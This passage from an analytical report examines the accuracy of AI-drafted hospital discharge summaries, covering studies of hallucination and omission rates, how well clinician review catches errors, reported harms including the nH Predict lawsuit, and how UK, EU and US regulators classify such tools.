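Errors probably cluster within texts. A model that misreads who the patient is talking about may get three sentences wrong in a row, while a simple case may produce no errors. At this rate, a hundred texts of 30 sentences would contain about 44 hallucinations. If these occurred independently, they would affect about 36 texts. If they always came in threes, they would affect only about 15, but a GP reading one of those would be badly misled.

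Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 100 visits to UCSF's emergency department, and two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary. They found that 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something relevant and 10% contained an inaccuracy, while 33% had no errors. The 42% is a share of summaries and the earlier 1.47% is a share of sentences, so comparing them requires the same arithmetic as before. The typical summary had 235 words, or perhaps 15 sentences, and 42% of such summaries would contain a hallucination if about 3.6% of sentences did. That is about two and a half times 1.47%, a much smaller gap than the nearly thirtyfold difference between the raw figures.

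The number of errors found also depends on the record used for checking. For emergency visits, the trainees compared each summary with a single doctor's note, so anything absent from that note counted as a hallucination. The software the researchers used to remove names and other identifying details had sometimes blanked out medical facts too, and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. This accounts for 15 of the 48 hallucinations they list, and most of those 15 would not happen in a hospital that used its full records.

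Another 27 of the 48 hallucinations were about what should happen after the visit, such as appointments, medicines to continue, and reasons to come back. Removing the effect of the blanks would therefore still leave the kind of hallucination that a GP or patient is most likely to act on.

UCSF's study of hospital stays used all the notes and found 23 hallucinations in 100 AI narratives, so at most 23% of the narratives contained any. That is well below the 42% for emergency visits, even though the hospital stays were longer and more complicated. The model was newer, and having more notes to check against probably helped too.

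Which cases are chosen also affects the figures. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a Swiss test of three openly available models, found that simpler cases consistently got better ratings. Imperial's development study found no significant link between length of stay and whether a doctor would sign the summary, but it had only 48 assessments, so it could easily have missed one.

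The number of omissions found also depends on the reviewers, because doctors differ about what a summary should include. A surgeon may see no need to mention a patient's housing problems, while the patient's GP might consider them the most important thing in the letter. The doctors in the Swiss study agreed only weakly with one another. Agreement was high in Groningen, but most scores there were 4 or 5 out of 5, which left less room for disagreement.

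Hiding who or what wrote a summary doesn't fully remove bias. Doctors use more abbreviations than models, and the San Francisco team acknowledged that its reviewers might have guessed which summaries people had written. Doctors reviewing the summaries could then mark the AI ones down because they distrust AI, or up because they hate paperwork.

### Medicines are a weak point

A mistake about medication can do harm quickly, because a patient may take the wrong tablets the evening she gets home. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026) suggests that models are particularly unreliable when summarising medication information. Thirty-one clinicians in Belgium each checked GPT-4o's summaries of 30 discharge letters, section by section. The letters were based on real ones, with details altered to protect patients' identities.

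Across all sections, the clinicians found the content correct and complete 78% of the time. Missing information was the most common error, as in San Francisco. The medication section scored worst, had the most hallucinations, and produced the least agreement among the clinicians. Nearly 70% of the overall ratings were still "good" or "very good", so a summary can make a good general impression even when its list of medicines is wrong.

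GPT-4o had an easier job in this study than a hospital drafting tool has, because it was shortening finished letters in which a doctor had already settled what the patient was taking. A drafting tool has to work from ward notes, where a doctor may have stopped a blood pressure tablet on Monday because of the patient's kidneys and restarted it at half the dose on Thursday, leaving both entries in place. It can also mistake a prescription for a dose given. One of the emergency summaries in San Francisco reported that a patient had received paracetamol that had only been prescribed.

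This evidence supports NHS England's decision to have clinicians write the medication changes themselves. That decision doesn't remove the risk, because the narrative the AI drafts will often mention drugs too. If the narrative gives one dose and the medication list another, the GP has to work out which is right.

### How serious the errors are

Williams and colleagues had a senior emergency doctor rate the harm of every error GPT-4 made, on the same 0-to-7 scale. The average was 0.57, lower than for hospital stays. Hallucinations were the least harmful type on average, at 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. Many hallucinations were standard advice, such as telling a patient to see her family doctor, which is harmless unless she thinks someone has already made the appointment.

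In the worst error, a hallucination, GPT-4 wrote that a patient with a migraine had been diagnosed with vertigo, probably caused by a stroke. The error scored 6, for potential severe permanent harm. A family doctor who believed it might start drugs to prevent another stroke, and the false diagnosis would stay in the patient's records for years. The model had filled in a blank in this case, so the error might not have happened with the full note. Two omissions scored 4. One was that staff had activated the emergency procedure for a suspected stroke, and the other was an eye pressure measurement.

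A hospital should therefore be wary of averages when it decides whether a tool is safe. Three errors in these 100 summaries scored 4 or more. At that rate, a hospital that discharges 1,000 patients a week would have about 30 such errors a week before anyone checked the drafts. The average of 0.57 doesn't show how often these errors occur. The scores also don't show how many patients would be hurt, because they record what a reviewer thought could happen. For example, the patient with a migraine would probably tell her doctor that nobody had said anything about a stroke.

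### Comparing AI with doctors

An AI draft should be compared with the summary the patient would otherwise get. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than 15 years of research showing that conventional reports are often incomplete or late, or lack a workable plan for care after discharge. If a hospital's doctors made three errors per summary, rejecting a tool that made two of the same kind would leave patients worse off. Studies that test only the AI, like the one on emergency visits, can't show whether doctors make more errors than the AI does.

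AI summaries can be as good as doctors' and still be unsafe. In the London results, about 451 clinicians' summaries in 1,000 stays would have a high harm score for the clinical summary, compared with about 262 AI versions. That large improvement matters when deciding whether to replace the present system, but 262 is still a lot, and that number should guide how carefully to check each draft.

The doctors' error rate also varies from place to place. AI drafts may contain more errors than doctors' summaries at a hospital where doctors have time to write and seniors check their work, but far fewer where exhausted juniors write them at the end of a shift. A hospital in Leeds can't tell from London's result which situation it is in. It would have to check a sample of its own doctors' summaries before buying the tool, which would be worth doing anyway.

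Even when doctors and a model have equal error rates, the model's errors can also affect more patients. A doctor who always forgets to mention pending test results affects only their own patients, while a prompt that leads a model to omit them affects patients in every hospital that uses it. The model's mistake is easier to fix once somebody notices, since changing one prompt is simpler than retraining hundreds of doctors. Until then, it could do much more damage, and a study of 100 summaries might miss it if it affects only patients with an unusual condition.

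### Old models' error rates don't describe new ones

The emergency study shows that the figures can change quickly. Williams and colleagues gave the same 100 notes to GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, using the same prompt and reviewers.

| Share of emergency summaries | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| With an inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| With a hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| With an omission | 50% | 47% |
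| With no errors | 10% | 33% |

With GPT-4, inaccuracies fell by nearly three-quarters, but omissions hardly fell. Its summaries were about a third shorter, which may partly explain why, since a shorter text has room for fewer facts. Even a better model also has no information about which facts a particular reader wants unless someone provides it.

The study came out in 2025, but both models date from 2023. After researchers choose a model, doctors have to read hundreds of pages and the results have to pass peer review, so published error rates are nearly always for models that hospitals have stopped using or soon will. The 42% figure comes from GPT-4 as it was in 2023, working from partly blanked-out notes, so it doesn't measure the hallucination rate of AI summaries in late 2026.

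More recent results suggest that models have improved, but they don't show by how much. GPT-5.2 left out less than doctors did at Stony Brook, and TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a low potential for harm in a Stanford pilot that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither evaluation used the San Francisco cases, so different patients, prompts or reviewers could explain some of the apparent progress. The London study also suggests that results depend on more than the model. GPT-4o mini was not the strongest model of its time, but it compared far better with doctors than GPT-4 Turbo had in San Francisco. Imperial had designed its prompt with doctors over several rounds, and the clinicians' summaries used for comparison seem to have been poor.

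A fairer test of progress would be to run each new model on the same notes and have the same doctors check the results. A hospital could do this with 100 of its own past stays and repeat it whenever the model changes. It would need to know when the supplier updates the model, because an error rate measured on the old version may not apply to the new one. In Groningen, Epic chose and maintained the model, and the research team could not adjust or replace it.

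## Whether clinician review catches the errors

Clinicians catch some of the errors in AI drafts and miss others, but the two most relevant studies did not measure what share of errors clinicians catch. At Stanford, doctors used AI drafts for real patients and reported the errors they noticed. In New York, doctors edited summaries under time pressure, and reviewers still found the AI-written summaries slightly less accurate than the human-written ones.

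### Ten weeks on a Stanford ward

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes MedAgentBrief, a drafting tool that Stanford researchers built and tried on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in California from August to October 2025. Every night it wrote a new summary of each patient's stay from the doctors' notes. According to TechTarget, the tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a first draft from the admission notes and the latest note. It then revised the draft by going through the notes in date order, with cross-checks and citations meant to reduce hallucinations. The unit's 11 doctors received the summaries by secure email each morning and could ignore them.

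They used AI text in the final summary for 219 of 384 discharges (57%). They also gave feedback on 100 of the unedited drafts.

| Doctors' feedback | Drafts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Contains an omission | 25 |
| Contains an inaccuracy | 20 |
| Contains a hallucination | 2 |
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Potential for mild harm | 11 |
| Potential for moderate harm | 1 |

The doctors thought harm was unlikely for nine of the 11 drafts with potential for mild harm. Stanford University gives 21 rather than 11, but that must be a mistake, because the ratings would then add up to 110 instead of 100.

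The draft with potential for moderate harm said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course, and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A family doctor might have mistaken the tablets for the end of that course and stopped them too early. Two independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

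These figures are encouraging, but the doctors could only report errors they noticed. If a draft left out a scan result and the doctor had also forgotten it, the feedback form would show no omission and the summary would go out without the result. The true share of drafts with omissions is therefore probably higher than 25%. Reviewers in the San Francisco study checked AI narratives against all the notes and found an average of 1.75 omissions per narrative. Stanford's newer model was probably better, but some of the difference may come from how thoroughly people checked.

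The feedback was also selective. Doctors commented on 40% of the drafts they used and 7% of those they didn't. They may have rejected some drafts because they were bad but left no feedback on them, which would make the tool look better than it was. The bigger worry for patients is the 131 drafts that doctors used without giving feedback, because a doctor too busy to fill in the form may also have been too busy to check the draft carefully. Doctors rated no draft as capable of severe harm, but even in a random sample of 100, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

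All the ratings describe drafts before editing. The pilot therefore shows that doctors found errors, but not how many remained in the summaries they signed. Without a control group, it also can't show whether those summaries were safer than the ones the same doctors would have written alone.

### Less exhaustion, but little time saved

The doctors' average score on a work exhaustion scale from 0 to 4 fell from 1.75 before the pilot to 1.20 after it. The drop was statistically significant, but only ten doctors completed both surveys. Two of them became more exhausted, and three reported a higher mental workload. The doctors also knew they were getting a tool that many of them wanted, which could have lowered their scores, as could a quieter few weeks on the unit.

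The doctors thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary. Electronic record logs showed a saving of at most 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, which was not statistically significant. Two of the seven doctors with earlier data for comparison took longer with the tool. Nearly a third of the doctors' estimates put the saving at more than 15 minutes, which is longer than the 10.7 minutes the logs recorded for a summary before the tool.

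The researchers' explanation is that revising a draft feels like less work than starting from nothing. The doctors may also have been partly right, because the logs measured time spent in the discharge summary and may have missed time that doctors used to spend reading notes before they began to write. April Liang, a Stanford doctor who worked on the study, estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes. If a draft spares her ten minutes of reading, the logs might not show that saving, though they also wouldn't show the time she spends reading the draft in her email. But doctors need to read the notes to discover what a draft has left out.

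Doctors did not finish summaries sooner with the drafts either. The time from discharge to a completed summary did not change significantly for six of the seven doctors and rose by 4.3 days for the seventh.

After the pilot, the tool stayed in routine use until April 2026, when Stanford turned it off because its records supplier was about to introduce a similar one. The results may not apply to the replacement. Stanford's researchers plan to develop a system for evaluating suppliers' tools.

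### Why omissions are harder to catch than false statements

Suppose the draft for the woman with pneumonia wrongly lists a visit from a kidney specialist. Her doctor may remember that no specialist came and, if not, can search the notes for the visit. If the draft leaves out the repeat blood test, nothing on the page prompts the doctor to look for it, so the doctor has to remember the test or go back to the record.

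If a draft makes 20 statements and the doctor needs ten seconds to check each against its source, checking them all takes a little over three minutes. To find omissions, the doctor has to read the notes in full. A six-day stay might produce 40 notes, which would take 20 minutes to read at 30 seconds each. That is about twice as long as Stanford's doctors spent in a discharge summary before they had the tool, so a thorough search for omissions would take far more time than the draft saved.

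In practice, doctors check the drafts from memory. This should work fairly well for a doctor who has looked after the patient all week, but not for one who took over that morning. Liang found the drafts especially helpful for complicated patients with long stays whom she met shortly before they left, and said they highlighted things she "wasn't fully aware of". One draft mentioned a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the stay but mattered to the patient's family doctor. In such cases the tool may prevent an omission the doctor would have made alone. But the doctors who benefit most from a draft are often the least able to tell what is missing from it. If the draft had left out the anaemia, Liang might well not have noticed.

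According to the Stanford paper, as TechTarget quotes it, most of the omissions were of three types: missing plans for stable long-term conditions, failure to convey doubts about the diagnosis, and too little emphasis on an important detail. The paper adds that doctors could identify these omissions during review and that the omissions did not change immediate decisions about care. The claim that doctors could identify them is circular, because the study could count only the omissions that doctors had identified. The effect on immediate decisions is a weak test for a document meant to guide care over the following weeks. If doctors treated a shadow on a patient's lung as pneumonia but could not rule out cancer, leaving out their doubt would change nothing on the day she went home, but it could mean that her GP never arranged another X-ray.

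Some omissions were unavoidable because the tool wrote its drafts at midnight, so they could not include anything that happened on the day of discharge, when doctors often settle the final plan. A doctor who knows this can add that day's events, but a new doctor who assumes the draft is up to date might not.

### Errors that survived editing in New York

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, simulated the review of AI drafts at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. An early version of Epic's tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarised 100 general medical stays of four to eight days. Ten trainee doctors then edited these summaries and those written by the patients' own clinicians, without being told which were which. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three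 minutes to improve each summary.

The trainees changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions in pairs, with two doctors judging each pair. They judged the edited AI summaries more complete, but overall quality did not differ significantly.

The AI summaries did worse on false statements, termed confabulations in the study. The senior doctors saw no difference in 129 of 200 comparisons. They judged the clinician's original summary freer of false statements in 52 and the AI summary freer in 19. Most of the differences were small, and the clinician's version was much better in only nine of the 52. The study did not assess whether the false statements could have harmed a patient.

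Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more errors in their documents than they do now. They mention automation bias as one possible reason, but the study can't isolate it. The senior doctors compared only the edited summaries, so nobody knows how many false statements the trainees started with. If the AI summaries had ten and the clinicians' had five, and trainees caught 60% in both, four would remain in the AI versions and two in the others, even though the trainees had checked both just as carefully. The trainees also weren't told which summaries AI had written, although they may have guessed, so they had less reason to defer to a machine. They may instead have found errors harder to spot in fluent text.

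The study's conditions were also artificial. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (2025), a commentary on the study, Subramanian and Rosner point out that ten minutes may not be enough to detect subtle errors in an unfamiliar patient's record. A doctor on a ward usually knows the patient, which should help. But ward doctors also get interrupted, and no researcher gives them a quality standard to work towards.

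The software may have improved more than clinicians' review of its output has. The earlier models could not process a whole record at once, so the tool summarised individual notes, combined those summaries by day, and then summarised the differences between days. This often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can process far more text at once, so they don't need these steps.

Editing does some good. In the pilot trial with simulated patients, AI drafts that doctors had edited scored higher in most areas than unedited ones. To measure how many errors review catches, researchers could put known errors into drafts, have doctors review the drafts during ordinary shifts, and count the errors left when the doctors sign. Telling half the doctors that a colleague had written the drafts would show whether people are less careful with a machine's work. Repeating the test six months later would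 show whether doctors become less careful as they get used to the tool. Subramanian and Rosner want long studies at several hospitals, partly because they fear that doctors who use these tools for years may start to copy the AI's habits, including its errors.

### What reviewers do at Chelsea and Westminster

At Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, clinicians still write the medication changes and the advice to the patient themselves. This reduces the possible time saving, but it is a sensible defence against automation bias. A doctor can approve a wrong dose in a draft without thinking, but has to look up what the patient is taking to write the medication changes.

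The tool also offers some help with checking the narrative it drafts. According to NHS England, the drafts included references to the clinical notes when the developers demonstrated the tool in September 2025. By April 2026, clinicians could also open the detailed standards for each section inside the tool, for example to see what a good follow-up plan should contain. This may help them notice omissions, because they can check the draft against a list of required items. It works for predictable items, such as pending test results, but less well for something specific to one patient.

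The hospital's team says that it found no safety issues in audits after discharge, and that a "rigorous clinical performance study" showed the summaries were better. Neither the hospital nor NHS England appears to have published that study. Without it, outsiders can't tell how many summaries the team checked, who judged them, or whether the judges compared them with the full record.

It is also unclear how the team measured its 30–40% time saving. On a 10.7-minute task, that would be three or four minutes, which is not far from Stanford's best result of 2.9 minutes (27%). Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70% in Welsh NHS* (2026) reports a larger saving from a small trial in Cardiff, where critical care clinicians spent 54% less time writing discharge letters. But that tool drafts notes from clinical conversations rather than condensing a week of records, and clinicians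 who took part in the conversation can check the draft against what they remember.

A doctor who finishes a discharge summary in half the time may have typed less or checked less, and the time saved doesn't show which. Hospitals should therefore report time savings together with the errors left in signed summaries.

It is still unclear how far the tool had got by April 2026. NHS England said that month that it had yet to reach the pilot stage, but Digital Health News reported that Chelsea and Westminster Hospital was already using it, and *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) had called this use a pilot in February. At the April meeting, NHS England also recorded positive feedback from clinical users, as well as audits after discharge, which make sense only if doctors had used the tool for real patients. On 29 April, EMJ reported that the tool was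 live at the hospital and used models from the Claude and ChatGPT families. *How we use AI to improve care*, an undated page from the hospital, says that the hospital is piloting it. Some doctors were probably using the tool for real patients before the national product formally entered its pilot. Nothing published since April appears to establish how widely doctors use it now.

### Links, automated checks and audits

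The most common safeguard is a link from each statement to its source note. Stanford's drafts had these links, and Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add them after the New York study. The links make false statements quicker to check, if the doctor opens them. They help less with outdated statements, because a link to Monday's plan will seem to confirm a test that someone cancelled on Wednesday. They don't help doctors find omissions, since a missing fact has no link. Stanford's results fit this pattern, with hallucinations in 2% of drafts and omissions in 25%.

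Software can look for missing facts. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a method from the Stanford team in which a jury of several language models judges whether facts are present in a summary, and concludes that the jury can reliably replicate expert judgement. Someone still has to decide which facts belong in the summary, and that is the hard part of spotting an omission. Models that check drafts may also miss the same things as the model that wrote them.

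In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,876 summaries that clinicians had graded, then ran the models on 107,000 summaries, too many for a team of doctors to read. The models' F1 scores for identifying "perfect" content were between 87% and 95%. The analysis revealed trends that ordinary sampling had missed.

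A model can have a high F1 score for recognising good summaries and still miss many flawed ones. Suppose 80 of 100 summaries are good, and a model passes 88, including all the good ones. Its F1 score is 95%, but it has caught only 12 of the 20 flawed summaries. Such a model is better suited to tracking whether a hospital's summaries are improving than to deciding whether one patient's summary is safe.

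Audits by people can be more thorough, but they need large samples to find rare errors. If one signed summary in 100 contains a serious error, an audit of 50 has a 61% chance of finding none. A hospital would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take a clinician 100 hours at 20 minutes per summary. The report of no safety issues at Chelsea and Westminster is therefore little evidence of safety without the number of summaries audited.

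NHS England also plans to track how long clinicians spend on reviews and how much they edit. *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies for publication*, from the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), reports that participants in a workshop on software that examines tissue slides suggested similar measures, including time per slide and how often the pathologist agrees with the AI. These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A doctor may make few edits because the draft is good or because the review was careless, and New York's trainees rewrote nearly a third of the AI text but still left false statements in it. Planting known errors to see whether clinicians catch them would be more informative, and this could be done safely in Chelsea and Westminster's training version, which uses invented patients.

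Monitoring also has to continue when the model changes. Templeman-Coleman (2026), in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*, describes how NHS England explored this with a simulated summarising tool. Monitoring data could trigger an update, such as a new model or prompt, and then show whether the tool still worked safely. Reviewers have to adapt to the new model too. A doctor who has learned that the old model gets dates wrong may keep checking dates and miss that the new one leaves out blood tests.

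GPs and patients can catch some of what hospital doctors miss. The woman with pneumonia knows whether a kidney specialist came to see her, and her GP may notice that the summary contradicts her earlier records. But neither is likely to notice that the summary omits a blood test they never heard about. Imperial College London plans to study whether GPs find AI-assisted summaries useful and easy to work with. At Chelsea and Westminster, the programme team had early indications in April that patients were getting fuller and more readable summaries, but had no figures on patients' experience. A hospital could also ask GPs, a month after discharge, whether they have since learned anything that the summary should have told them.

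## Reported harms and how the tools are regulated

Public reports of harm from these tools are very rare. In the clearest case involving an AI-written summary, a false diagnosis in London led to an unnecessary screening invitation. The scarcity of reports is only weak evidence of safety, because incident forms may not record whether AI wrote the text, and an omission may harm a patient weeks later in another service.

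### Incidents, near misses and potential harm

In July 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that a London man was mistakenly invited to a diabetic screening. Summaries in his medical record, written by Anima Health's AI tool Annie, falsely stated that he had diabetes and suspected heart disease. They also included a fake hospital address. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error. Their explanation doesn't rule out an AI error, since the software produced the false diagnosis and a person presumably let it into the record.

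The reported consequence was minor, but this was an actual incident because the false record changed what the health service did. A false diagnosis in a discharge summary could mislead a GP in the same way, although Annie isn't NHS England's discharge tool.

Near misses are errors that someone corrects before they affect a patient. Clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, say they often have to correct notes written by Abridge's software, according to the OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026). The OECD's entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so this claim still needs to be verified.

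Other findings concern only potential harm. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes, which turn doctor-patient conversations into notes. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the scribes regularly produced false or incomplete information that could lead to harmful treatment. The consultations were simulated, so no patient was at risk. Stanford (2026) reports no severe harm in its pilot, but this seems to refer to the doctors' ratings, and nobody appears to have tracked what happened to the patients.

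No public report appears to describe a patient harmed because a hospital followed a discharge prediction or a bed forecast. Such a case would be hard to recognise. If a model wrongly flags a patient as ready to leave and a doctor sends them home too soon, the patient's record will show the doctor's decision but may not mention the model's flag.

### Why incident reports miss these errors

Suppose the woman with pneumonia goes home with a summary that omits her repeat kidney test. Her GP doesn't order it, and three weeks later a different hospital admits her with kidney failure. Staff there may not find this unusual in an 82-year-old. If somebody does investigate, they will find a doctor's signature on the summary, and the incident form will probably describe a missed follow-up, which was already a common problem before AI. Unless the first hospital kept the model's original draft, nobody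 can tell whether the model omitted the test or the doctor deleted it.

Public reports will also tend to involve hallucinations, because patients can notice them more easily than omissions. The man in London, for example, could spot the error because he knew he didn't have diabetes.

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, run by the MHRA, and MAUDE, the US regulator's database of device problems, collect reports about medical devices. If a drafting tool is not legally a device, its maker has no duty under device law to report incidents to either database. Even a complete count from either one would therefore also leave out much of the harm relevant to this report.

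The labels and Yellow Card identifier that the BMA wants would let GPs report the right product when they suspect an error, but an omission that nobody suspects would still go unreported.

### nH Predict: a forecast that allegedly became a limit

The most serious allegations about this kind of prediction concern UnitedHealth, an American insurer. It sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after hospital, for example in a nursing facility.

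Patients and bereaved families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care, and threatened to fire employees who didn't follow the tool. Some patients then paid for their own care and others went without. The complaint alleges that patients got sicker or died as a result. UnitedHealth denies using the tool in this way. In Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, said that doctors decide what care is medically necessary and that nH Predict helps to plan recovery.

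InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours. If the projection is the median stay of similar patients, half of those patients stayed longer, so treating a reasonable forecast as a limit can cause harm even if the model is working as designed.

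The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appeal a denial win more than 90% of the time. Potter (2026) points out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that social media posts have turned this into a "90% error rate". The figure covers only denials that patients appealed. If ten of every 1,000 denied patients appeal and nine win, nine denials were wrong, but the appeals don't establish whether the other 990 were. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

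No court has decided whether the main allegation is true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed two of the seven claims to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Federal Medicare law blocked the other five. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that its clinical staff and doctors would make decisions about care, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether it kept that promise rather than whether the model was accurate.

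None of the plaintiffs had completed Medicare's four-stage appeals process, which patients normally have to finish before they can sue. The judge waived the requirement because UnitedHealth had allegedly made the process futile by issuing a new denial whenever a patient won, and by paying the few claims that got close to the final stage. At this point in a case, a judge assumes the allegations are true when deciding whether the case can go ahead.

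In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the development and use of nH Predict, but not its source code (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court postponed the question of whether the tool determines coverage. It also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes naviHealth made could also have contributed to it.

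In June 2026, two reports from the US health department's inspector general found that UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers denied such care more often than their peers, according to Becker's *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian*. Both reports flagged naviHealth's role in coverage decisions. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for class-action status. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

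A hospital's discharge model differs because it informs people who can examine the patient and who don't decide whether an insurer pays. But a hospital could create a similar problem if managers judged wards by how many patients left on the predicted day. It seems safer to treat a missed prediction as a reason to discuss the patient, as the Boston team did.

### How NHS England's tool became a Class I device

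In British law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA determines this purpose from the maker's instructions, labels and advertising. Devices range from Class I, the lowest risk, to Class III. An independent organisation called an approved body must assess and certify anything in Class IIa or above. Makers of ordinary Class I software certify it themselves.

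Makers of Class I devices must still register with the MHRA, monitor their products in use and report serious incidents through the Yellow Card scheme, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird. They must also investigate those incidents and look for significant increases in less serious ones. But no approved body checks how well they do this, as Tortus AI, which sells a self-certified Class I scribe, points out in its contribution to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

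NHS England told the Check and Challenge Group that its own Regulatory Affairs team had confirmed the discharge tool as Class I in January 2025, and that it had discussed this with the MHRA, though this does not establish that the MHRA approved the classification. In September 2025 the programme team told the group that talks with the MHRA about classification were still going on. By December, HSJ (2025), a health service trade journal, was describing a "spiralling regulatory row".

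EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool* (2026) reports that the tool is the first AI medical device with NHS England as its manufacturer. NHS England therefore makes the tool, classifies it and leads the health service that will use it. This is within the rules, since any company can classify its own Class I product, but it helps to explain why critics want an independent check.

The law classifies medical software mainly by its intended purpose. Software belongs in Class IIa if its maker intends it to allow "direct diagnosis", for example by providing decisive information for a diagnosis. Most other medical software is Class I. A tool that only condenses existing notes would therefore be hard to put in a higher class, however serious its omissions. Critics argue that Class I is too low because an omitted fact could harm a patient. In April 2026 a BMA member asked whether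 Class I was still appropriate as regulation of AI devices evolved, and NHS England answered that the tool complied with current law.

### The regulator's answer in July 2026

The MHRA's next guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), moved further from what the critics wanted. Published on 29 July, it covers AI scribes and related products. One of its examples is a product that drafts a discharge summary from the electronic patient record for a clinician to review and edit. The MHRA does not consider this a medical device, provided that the product isn't meant to produce or recommend new information that affects clinical decisions.

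NHS England's tool works from written notes, so guidance on voice products may not formally apply to it, but the example in that guidance describes almost exactly what the tool does. NHS England does not appear to have announced whether the tool will stay in Class I. In a separate July report, it still intended to certify Safe Summarisation, a prototype that summarises hospital notes, as a Class I device.

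The guidance reversed earlier policy. NHS England had urgently halted the use of scribes that were not at least Class I medical devices, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. In *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* (2025), Sinclair McAusland had understood the MHRA's position to be that AI transcribers were medical devices if they produced summaries for a medical purpose.

The new boundary depends heavily on what the maker intends. Suppose a doctor's note asks for the woman's kidney test to be repeated in a week. A model that copies this request into the draft is doing administrative work. If its maker designs it to detect her falling kidney function and suggest the test without a doctor's request, the product recommends follow-up care and becomes a device. If a model meant only to summarise adds a made-up appointment, the product doesn't automatically become a device, because the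 MHRA holds that unintended outputs do not in themselves create a new purpose. The MHRA still expects makers to design their products to reduce such errors.

Advertising can also determine whether a tool counts as a medical device. In another of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises a conversation becomes a device when its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that similar tools could face different rules because of their marketing, and that summarising already involves judging which facts matter. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who point out that doctors have no training in assessing these products.

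Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told Health Business (*MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*) that hospitals and suppliers had asked for clarity and that the guidance would speed up the use of lower-risk tools. His case is stronger for the checks made before a product goes on sale, because Class I manufacturers certify themselves and dropping that step removes little independent scrutiny. Losing the duty to monitor products and report serious incidents matters more, because the worst omissions may come to light only after the patient has gone home.

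### Other tools and other countries

The same test of purpose should apply to discharge predictions in Britain. A model sold to help a pharmacy plan the next day's work probably isn't a medical device. If its maker claims it identifies patients who are medically safe to go home, it probably is one, although the July guidance doesn't discuss such models. Bed forecasts are the least likely to qualify, because they predict numbers of patients and play no direct part in diagnosis or treatment.

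The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about software, generally putting a medical device in Class IIa or higher if clinicians use its information to make diagnosis or treatment decisions. A discharge model that doctors used to decide whether a patient still needed hospital treatment might fall under this rule, while a bed forecast probably would not. The position is less clear for drafting tools. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, another law firm's analysis, notes continuing uncertainty about how the EU will treat voice products. EU device rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so a drafting tool that is exempt in England might need certification there.

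In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for hospital administrative support from the definition of a medical device. This probably covers most bed management, and may cover drafting if the software only restates the record. The Act also excludes some software that gives clinicians recommendations, provided they can review the basis for those recommendations themselves. Discharge predictions are harder to classify. A doctor can't easily check a probability calculated from 200 features, as in Oxford's model, but a hospital might use that probability only to plan staffing. The OECD's entry reports that the US government has proposed changes that could loosen the safeguards on AI documentation.

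### Who is responsible for a signed summary

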